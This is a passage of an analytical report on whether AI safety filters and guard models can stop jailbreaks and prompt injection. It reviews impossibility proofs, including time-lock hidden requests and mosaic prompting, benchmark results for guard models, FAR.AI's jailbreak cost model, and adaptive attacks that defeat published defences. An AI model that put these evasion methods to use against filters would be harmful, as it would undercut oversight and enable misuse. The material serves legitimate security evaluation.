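In other words, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that would look like this one after the easiest disguise that works. The probability for honest mail stays the same, because the model assumes that honest senders don't adapt. Dalvi and colleagues built such a filter, and it missed only 93 of the 481 disguised messages. It blocked no honest mail, while the ordinary filter had blocked two honest messages. Since spammers no longer sent undisguised spam, the new filter could be more lenient with honest messages that resembled it. When the adversary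 replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

These conditions strongly favoured the new filter. Each player knew the other's payoffs, and the filter had an exact model of how the adversary chose its disguises, while the adversary assumed it faced the ordinary filter. In a longer version, where both sides kept adapting and the adversary could add words, the game never stabilised. Words that had looked honest became suspicious once spammers used them, so spammers dropped them, and they eventually looked honest again. A company that retrains an AI filter only on the latest attacks could likewise make an old attack work again.

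The game leaves open whether a good enough filter could detect every disguise the adversary might use. Three later arguments, all about language models, are meant to show that no filter can.

### An argument from Gödel's theorem

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that can defeat it. Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the argument in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. It adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

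Vassilev treats every guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. If prompts can have any length, the policy blocks infinitely many of them, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless words. For a large number n, the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.

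Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. Then someone could write a program that searches all blocked prompts and possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program's length is fixed except for the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If n is a million, that is only 20 bits. For a large enough n, the program is much shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

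Vassilev's proof doesn't seem to establish its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. The proof applies unchanged to a filter that blocks every prompt, yet no attack can get past such a filter. A real filter also doesn't need to prove anything. It can block whatever looks suspicious, though this will cause some false alarms.

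Real models accept prompts of limited length, so Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for finite systems. It follows the same steps and has the same gap. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every blocked prompt, which makes the statement about program length false. The checker does not confirm the statement, which is correct, but Vassilev counts this as a truth that the checker cannot establish.

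The article also contains a less formal argument based on the ambiguity of language, which is more convincing than the proof. Dual-use questions, such as how people break the encryption that banks use, have no single correct reading. If a policy has a finite number of rules and people can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, some phrasing will probably get past the filter. This is a reason to expect holes in any useful filter, though it doesn't prove that they exist.

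### Requests hidden from a faster filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with Vassilev's proof. It requires the filter to let innocent prompts through, which rules out a filter that blocks everything, and the prompt its filter fails to recognise is an actual harmful request. In the paper's setting, a company has a powerful model that it doesn't trust. The company can query the model while training an input filter, but the finished filter has no access to the model's internals and must run significantly faster than the model.

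Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which cryptographers invented in the 1990s to send messages "to the future". The puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set amount of computation. For example, start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The result is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut, because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Ten squarings give 2 to the power of 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16. When 77 is replaced by a number hundreds of digits long and there are vastly more squarings, the person who made the puzzle can still use the shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

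The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in an ordinary-looking prompt. Any varied source of innocent prompts involves some randomness in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues replace that randomness with a puzzle and an encrypted request, which look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. They then construct a model that recovers both from the prompt, solves the puzzle, and answers the hidden request. On nearly all innocent prompts, it behaves exactly like the original model. If a much faster filter could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, someone could use it to learn about the puzzle's solution without doing the squarings, which contradicts the cryptographic assumption.

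Nobody has proved that the squarings can't be shortened, but decades of experience support the assumption, and most of modern cryptography relies on similar ones. The bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns a model built for the purpose. It shows that any model could be modified so that no fast input filter can protect it, but it doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT is such a model. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result.

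Ball and colleagues admit that their model may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. Their example is Ethereum, a system for digital contracts, where an attacker in 2016 used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal more than $60 million. This is a fair warning to anyone who relies on an input filter alone, but a company can't tell from it how likely its own model is to have the weakness.

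The main theorem no longer applies if the filter is as powerful as the model, because the filter can then solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues doubt that such a filter would make sense, since a company could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would otherwise have to find a way to keep the filter itself safe. The first objection seems weaker for companies that mostly trust their model and want a second check on a small share of its traffic, as in a cascade. But the theorem still applies to the cascade's low-compute first classifier, and any request that classifier lets through never reaches the more powerful one.

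Two further theorems cover filters with much more computing power, including ones stronger than the model. Both theorems assume that the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that attackers can use to encrypt their requests. Someone would have to build or sabotage the model to do this, so the results matter more to a company that uses a model it can't inspect than to one guarding its own model against outside users.

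An output filter has an advantage over an input filter because the answer may be in plain language even if the request is hidden. Ball and colleagues also have a theorem for output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. However, it assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult when the answer appears. They give a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers as an example of an answer whose harm is hard to judge. They acknowledge that output filtering is easy where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore less worrying for a complete set of weapon instructions, which an expert could recognise on reading, than for advice whose harm appears only after someone follows it.

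Rewriting prompts before they reach the model, as a text normaliser does, doesn't necessarily help either. Ball and colleagues connect this defence to watermarking, which hides a detectable mark in text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a harmful request can survive a filter that makes only those edits. This result requires such a watermark, and they note that fully provable watermarking is beyond the current state of the art.

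Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters that work from outside the model, as all of these do. A model has to decode a hidden request before answering it, so its internal activations may contain what the prompt concealed. A linear probe reads those activations, so the main theorem doesn't cover it, but only testing can show how well a probe recognises such requests.

### Meaning that the text does not settle

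*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes three related arguments about filters that try to classify text by its meaning. The first concerns computer programs, which models often write. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is forbidden. For example, a program might run a long calculation and erase a disk if the calculation ever ends. Whether the program is harmful depends on whether the calculation ends, which no general method can determine for all calculations.

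Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to models with limited inputs and outputs. They cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. But "undecidable" only means that every method fails on some programs. A filter can still be right about most programs and block the ones it can't classify.

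The second argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a customer and the lemonade chatbot have agreed that "Good morning" stands for the secret recipe. An output filter that sees only "Good morning" can't detect this. The general proof assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the recipient can decode it, that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the filter can't determine which code the user has in mind. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. Any permitted text might therefore be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that blocks any text must block every text.

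The proof is correct on these assumptions, but it includes codes that would be useless to an attacker. A customer who writes a codebook in which "Good morning" means the full recipe must already have the recipe. A useful code has to work on answers the customer hasn't seen, so the customer must give the model a general rule. Unless the customer and the model agreed on the rule elsewhere, it appears in the conversation, where an exchange classifier can read it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters that consider inputs and outputs together. They add that such filters would still have to judge the instructions in the input, which raises the problem with programs again. They also note that 2023 models often made mistakes when following complicated rules, which gave some protection then but probably gives less with today's models.

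The third argument concerns harm in pieces, which Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompting. They describe a forbidden text w as a set of pieces e₁ to eₙ put together according to a structure S:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

Asking for the pieces of a prohibited answer in separate conversations works against both keyword rules and filters that interpret meaning. Even if a filter permits only two answers, each answer can carry one bit of information, so a long enough series could carry any text.

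That extreme case shows that knowing an attack exists tells us little about how much work it takes. A text of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 separate conversations, and an account that held that many would be hard to overlook. Requesting larger pieces takes fewer conversations, but the attacker has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues make the same point with letters of the alphabet. Every filter permits individual letters, but someone who knows which ones to use, and in what order, already has the text.

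They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem instead of expecting better classifiers to solve it. One of their proposals is access control, which limits what untrusted users and sources can reach. Another is to accept only prompts and answers from an approved list. In principle, a developer could then check every combination in advance, although even this might be impractical. An approved list also removes the variety of innocent prompts that Ball and colleagues' proof needs. A strong guarantee is therefore possible, but only if the model becomes little more than a large lookup table and loses most of what makes a chatbot useful.

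### The existence of an attack and its cost

Even when a proof shows that a prompt can evade a filter, an attacker still has to find that prompt. Lowd and Meek studied this problem in *Adversarial Learning*, a year after Dalvi and colleagues' paper. They called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and asked how much an attacker must learn about it to construct an attack. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features such as the words in an email, they found efficient ways to learn enough, and demonstrated them on spam data. Finding an attack can therefore be easy when the filter is simple, but their result doesn't show how hard it is when the filter is itself a language model.

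A rough formula helps to separate the two questions. Let q be the chance that one attempt finds a working jailbreak, c the cost of an attempt, G the value of one successful use to the attacker, and N the number of times the attacker can use the jailbreak before the company repairs the filter. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/q of them on average, so the search pays only if

c / q < N × G.

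Suppose an attempt costs $2 in time and fees. If one attempt in 10,000 works, finding a jailbreak costs $20,000 on average, and if one in 10 million works, it costs $20 million. An impossibility theorem can at most show that q is greater than zero, which is true in both cases. Yet the first filter would be within reach of a small criminal group, and the second would deter nearly everyone. (Attackers who learn from their failures will pay less than the formula suggests.)

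Vassilev draws a similar practical conclusion. His proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding a working prompt, and a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against updated ones. In NIST's announcement of the proof in June 2026, he said the aim is a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constant red-teaming, in which a company's own testers look for new attacks before real attackers do, and continuous updates to block what they find. He also wants companies to plan how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

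In the formula, red-teaming and updates lower q and N, and limiting the damage lowers G. This conclusion makes sense for any filter with holes, whatever their cause, so it doesn't depend on the disputed step in Vassilev's proof. It does depend on who the attackers are. Vassilev compares a jailbreak to a zero-day exploit, a software flaw that only the attacker knows about, and says that finding and using such flaws has often taken the resources of a state. An intelligence service may have the resources to beat a filter that an amateur can't. An attacker who wants one answer about a biological weapon may also value it far more than a spammer values one delivered email.

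The jailbreak also becomes more valuable when people share it, since only the finder has to do the search. NIST warns in its announcement that once a flaw is found in one company's system, attackers soon try it on others with the same weakness. A company may therefore have to make the search take more effort than it is worth to a whole community of attackers. None of the three theoretical arguments gives a value for c or q, so developers have to estimate them by attacking their own filters.

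## Tests with fixed collections of known attacks

A simple way to estimate how often attacks get past a filter is to collect known attacks and run them all against it. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the best filter failed on most prompts that were new to it. In another, at least one filter could detect nearly every published jailbreak. The third found hundreds of working jailbreaks on two commercial systems and none on two others.

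### Ten downloadable guards

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly downloadable monitoring classifiers, called guard models, from developers such as Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. The test had 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and many gave a professional or academic reason for a questionable request. Each model classified each prompt once.

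Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, judging 85.3% of the prompts correctly. But 935 of the 1,445 prompts were harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 64.7%, and seven of the ten guards scored lower. In real traffic, harmful messages are rare, and a filter that blocked nothing would score almost 100%, so the two error rates are more informative than overall accuracy.

| Guard | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
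|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 18.0% | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 22.0% | 8.2% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 22.9% | 12.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 42.4% | 35.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 50.1% | 34.3% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 78.2% | 2.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Young's main finding is the difference between the last two columns. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell by 57.2 percentage points on the new prompts. One possible reason is benchmark contamination, where test prompts end up in a model's training data. The published collections had been on the internet for a year or more, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. A guard can then recognise a familiar prompt without having learned what makes it harmful.

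The comparison isn't quite fair because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. The larger share raises the public-set score of a permissive guard such as LlamaGuard-3-8B, which passes nearly everything and so gets the harmless prompts right. The same totals imply that it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, so its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop is real, since it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones.

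Young acknowledges that even a real drop doesn't prove contamination. The guards may have learned the style of the public prompts, or the new prompts may be harder. A drop on new prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones would point to memorisation, but Young's new prompts were of a different kind. The guards did worst on the 28 that used corporate language, with an error rate of 96.8% across all models.

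The labels on some of the new prompts are also debatable. The printed examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A shop might want its chatbot to refuse the refund, but a filter for dangerous content has no obvious reason to block the plea. Annotators in the study agreed very closely on the labels, but the guard's developer may have had a different policy in mind. With only 145 prompts, the accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 8 points.

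Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and highlights Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B because it lost only 6.5 points on new prompts. But a guard that guessed at random would lose nothing. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was right about half the time on the new prompts and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones, so few companies would want it. It seems better to judge guards by their miss rate on new prompts together with their false alarm rate.

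The study also found that a guard's accuracy can depend on its template, the instructions placed around the prompt. Young tested five of the guards with seven templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point, while that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A company that chooses a guard from a leaderboard but writes its own template may therefore get quite different accuracy from what the leaderboard shows.

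Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, according to an automated count that Young checked only on a sample. Young worries that such a guard could itself produce harmful text. A company can keep that text from users by never showing them the guard's output, but it also has to decide what happens when the guard returns no verdict. If the system treats a missing verdict as permission, an attacker can get a prompt through by making the guard answer it instead of classifying it.

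### Published jailbreaks against a filtered model

Young tested guards on their own, whereas Xin and colleagues placed filters before and after a model, as a company would. They merged five published benchmarks, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They then tried ten published attacks on seven models, though not every attack on every model, and checked which attempts each of six filters would have caught.

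For nearly every attack technique, at least one of the six filters could detect it. This is a generous standard, because a company has to choose its filter before the attack arrives, and if it runs all six, it gets every filter's false alarms. The error rates on ordinary requests, with no jailbreak applied, show how much this matters.

| Filter | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 23% | 5% |
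| LlamaGuard | 4% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 53% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 3% | 12% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 1% | 14% |

PromptGuard caught almost every attack, but it also flagged all 417 harmless prompts, so its results don't show whether the attacks were detectable.

o3 performed much better. It let through at most 9% of attempts in any combination of attack and model, while flagging 14% of the harmless requests. But it took about 250 times as long as LlamaGuard and cost just under one cent per sample. A service with 10 million exchanges a day would spend $96,000 a day, which explains why a company might reserve such a model for the last stage of a cascade.

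LlamaGuard had the best balance on ordinary requests but was less reliable under attack. For one automated attack on GPT-4o, 48% of attempts passed both of LlamaGuard's checks. Some of these may still have failed, because an attempt also passes if the model refuses and the filter correctly finds nothing harmful in the refusal. Without the filter, the attack succeeded 54% of the time. Xin and colleagues report the two rates separately in their main results, so the share of attempts that both passed the filter and produced a harmful answer could be anything from 2% to 48%.

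The study gives good evidence for checking outputs as well as inputs. One attack disguised requests as programming tasks. OpenAI's moderation service detected only 1% of these inputs on GPT-4 Turbo and 10% on GPT-4o, but it detected 53% and 59% of the corresponding outputs. GradSafe, which checks only inputs, caught none of the disguised requests on any model. It missed just 3% of harmful requests in plain language, so testing it only on those would not have revealed this weakness.

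Xin and colleagues also examined the false alarms. Most involved physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. Filters flagged harmless requests about the history of bomb technology, or for a poem about the Holocaust, because they resembled harmful ones in subject and vocabulary. The test deliberately used harmless requests that were close to harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer false alarms than the table shows.

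Xin and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on reducing false alarms, since the better filters already catch most of the attacks in the study. This is reasonable advice for those attacks, but most of them were designed to fool a model that had no filter. Their creators had no reason to evade one, so it isn't surprising that a filter stops many of them.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

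Neither study tested the safeguards of a current commercial system as a whole. Companies mostly describe their safeguards in their own terms, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to compare them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to provide a common measure with *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same attacks in June and July 2026 on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

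Timm and colleagues started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. They avoided exact copies because companies often block well-known prompts word for word. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each domain. Half stated a clearly harmful aim. The other half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. This was meant to exclude requests that would be innocent without the stated intention, since a model that answers those may only be answering a dual-use question.

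A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a given model and domain if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%). Testing every combination in full would have been too expensive, so each one first had to succeed on four of eight requests, then on 12 of another 24, before it was tested on the full set. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders found it compliant, relevant and sufficiently complete.

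| System | Universal, random search (of 1,000) | Universal, expert choice (of 500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 448 jailbreaks are each universal in at least one domain, but many are closely related, so they don't represent 448 separate flaws. The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. They mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively, since they did well in the same domains as the random attacks.

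Timm and colleagues first sent each request without a jailbreak and recorded how many of these plain requests each service blocked before the model produced anything. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all of them. Gemini's blocked at least 97% of biological requests but almost none in the other domains, and Grok's blocked more than 80% of biological requests and at most 39% elsewhere. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for both Gemini and Grok in all four other domains but not in biology. They found none in any domain where a service blocked at least 80% of the plain requests.

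This fits the idea that filters outside the model provide much of the protection, but it doesn't prove it. A company that filters biological requests may also train its model more carefully on biology. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in chemistry and explosives even though its service blocked few plain requests in those areas, so something other than early blocking must have stopped the attacks.

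Grading errors also weaken the biology result. A human check of 600 verdicts found that the graders had wrongly reported success in only 2.3% of failed attempts but had missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology they missed a third. If the graders missed a third of a technique's successes, a technique that worked on all 72 biological requests would score 67%, too low to count as universal. This can't happen to every technique, because the same method found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed 11.4% of successes.

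### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

In the leaderboard's best-known results, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and would cost more than $14,200 on the other two models, if such a jailbreak exists. The two smaller figures are FAR.AI's average spending per universal jailbreak found. FAR.AI found none on the other two models, so there was no average to calculate, and the larger figure comes from a more detailed model of an attacker who wants only one.

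This imagined attacker tests each combination on eight requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. The attacker tests the survivors on up to 103 requests, and stops at the first combination that passes. The number 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation. A test of that size wrongly accepts a technique that works on only 75% of requests about 5% of the time, and correctly accepts one that works on 85% about 80% of the time. The expected cost is

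c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × R.

Here c is the price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a combination passes the first test. The number of combinations is n, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so the attacker has to try n / W of them on average. R corrects for near-duplicates. It rises above 1 if all the successes are variations of one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate chances of finding one.

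In an example with invented numbers, each attempt costs 2 cents and one combination in ten survives the first test. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination, which cost 35 cents. If one combination in 200 passes both tests, the search costs $70. If near-duplicates double the effort, it costs $140.

When no combination works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. But 1,000 failures don't show that success is impossible. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance that n random ones would all fail is about

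e^(−np),

which is 5% when np is about 3. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. Timm and colleagues put 3 in place of W, and the result is the bound of $14,200.

The bound applies only to an attacker who keeps drawing from the same pool of combinations. The 1,000 failures give no such guarantee against an attacker with a better method, who draws from a different pool. The bound is also the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It reflects the limit of what the test could measure, so it can't show which of those systems is harder to break.

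The comparison of $58 with $14,200 also mixes the two methods. When Timm and colleagues applied the detailed formula to all four systems, Grok's costs ranged from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber, and Gemini's from $307 to $581. The $14,200 bound is 69 to 139 times Grok's figures and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. These differences are still large, and the order of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried.

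The order of the domains is less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), prices a cyber jailbreak on Grok at only $24, which makes cyber Grok's weakest domain. Under the detailed formula, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok had any jailbreaks. Neither result shows what a criminal would pay.

Both cover only the fees for using the model. They leave out the toolkit, which FAR.AI had already built, and the trouble of replacing accounts that a company closes.

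### Private prompts and repeated attempts

A public test loses value as developers train on it. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and keeps its test prompts private for this reason. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and include single-message and multi-turn attacks. On Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the measured chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. On OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical misuse.

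Few attackers stop after one attempt. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to an iAfrica report based on TechCrunch's. The iAfrica report doesn't specify how much they weaken.

The tracker's prompt injection test does account for repeated attacks. Within 15 attacks, planted instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

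### Why the results differ

Two fixed tests of LlamaGuard gave very different results. Xin and colleagues found that it caught 96% of harmful requests, while Young found that LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21.8%. Both may have tested the same model, since Xin and colleagues link to LlamaGuard-3-8B, but their description fits an older version.

The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Xin and colleagues' figure is for direct requests from well-known benchmarks, which are easy to recognise and may have been used in training. Most of Young's harmful prompts came from collections of jailbreaks, some of which tell a model to drop its restrictions without asking for anything dangerous. LlamaGuard's developers trained it to recognise harmful subjects such as violence and hate speech, so it may let these prompts through. Young counts this as a miss, but under LlamaGuard's policy it may be the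 right answer. The instructions given to the guard and the software that interprets its verdicts could also account for part of the gap.

Young's results also don't measure how well the filters of commercial services work. Young left those filters out because the services' terms restrict adversarial testing. A company can train a filter on its own service's traffic, combine it with probes and refusals, and update it after an attack. Timm and colleagues tested such systems as a whole, so their zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't contradict Young's poor results for downloadable guards. Their results for Grok and Gemini show that commercial services aren't always well protected.

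The studies also count different things. Young counts wrong verdicts on single prompts, Gray Swan counts single breaks, and FAR.AI counts techniques that work on three quarters of the requests in a domain. Suppose an attacker has 1,500 techniques and each works on two of 72 requests. By FAR.AI's measure, the attacker has no universal jailbreak, while counting single breaks gives a success rate of 2.8%. The lack of a universal jailbreak would hinder an attacker who needs help with every step of a long project, but not one who needs a single answer.

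### What passing a fixed test means

FAR.AI used its collection of jailbreaks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. A developer that fails is behind other companies, whose defences already stop the same attacks. Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't make a model secure.

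A developer could train a filter on all 67 techniques to pass the test, and a minimum standard is partly meant to make developers do this. Memorising individual prompts wouldn't help much, because FAR.AI can draw new combinations from more than 100 million. A developer would have to defend against the techniques themselves, which would also protect against people who copy them from a forum. A filter that has learned these techniques may still miss new ones, so FAR.AI plans to revise the collection as attacks change.

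The standard leaves out attacks that adjust to a system's responses, because they take too many resources to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. The test therefore omits the kind of attack most likely to succeed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Expert testers later succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

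FAR.AI's chief executive doesn't treat the zeros as proof of security. Five days after the leaderboard launched, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that the safeguards on leading models are not robust and that researchers consistently find ways around them. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that expert testers had broken every system they tried, although for some models the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months.

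A fixed test can't measure that kind of progress, because its attacks don't depend on how the filter responds. In FAR.AI's test, the last of the 1,500 combinations would have been the same whether the first 1,499 had succeeded or failed.

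## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the filter

Several years before chatbots became popular, image recognition researchers learned that a defence can stop every attack in a fixed set and still fail against an attacker who has studied the defence. Language model researchers later repeated many of their mistakes.

### The lesson from image classifiers

An image classifier assigns pictures to categories such as "dog" or "aeroplane". By 2013, researchers knew that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer. The standard way to find such changes is to follow the gradient, a calculation that shows which adjustments to the pixels would increase the classifier's error fastest. Some defences make the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, but the standard attack can't find them, so the defence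 does well in tests that use that attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, whose designers all claimed they could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the classifier. Seven relied on gradients being useless to attackers. Athalye and colleagues estimated usable ones and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. One team of designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues got around the difficulty and cut that classifier's accuracy under attack from 32.8% to zero. They couldn't refute the claims made for the remaining two defences, which both used adversarial training, though the stronger of the two classified only 47% of pictures correctly under attack.

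"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" calls an attack adaptive only if someone designs it after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. If the developers then change the defence, the old result no longer counts and someone has to attack the new version. The paper also recommends trying several attacks on each input and counting a success if any of them works. Suppose one attack gets five of ten requests past a filter, and another gets the other five past it. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who uses both gets all ten through.

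Researchers took the advice, and the share of new defences published with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 recent defences, nearly all of which had passed such tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The teams that built these defences had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the teams had tried, but no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. The developers of 12 defences accepted the results, and the developers of the other did not reply.

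A developer's claim that a test was adaptive is therefore not enough, and neither is passing a checklist. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of useless gradients, such as an attacker with less knowledge doing better than one with more. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so a weak defence can pass the checklist.

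### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test, compared with 96% under the adaptive attack.

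Four of the 12 defences were filters. Nasr and colleagues tested them in AgentDojo, a simulation in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while reading text that an attacker may have planted. An automated attacker had up to 800 tries in each of 80 scenarios, and after each try it received the filter's verdict and confidence score. In the results below, the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the median number of tries excludes scenarios in which the attacker never succeeded.

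| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time but the adaptive one in only 29% of scenarios, which makes it the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so the fixed test was enough to show that they were weak at this task. Protect AI and PIGuard did better but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such filters would keep their advantage if developers tuned them to an acceptable false alarm rate. They also write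 that all the filters substantially harmed the agent's usefulness, but PromptGuard reduced it by only two percentage points with this model.

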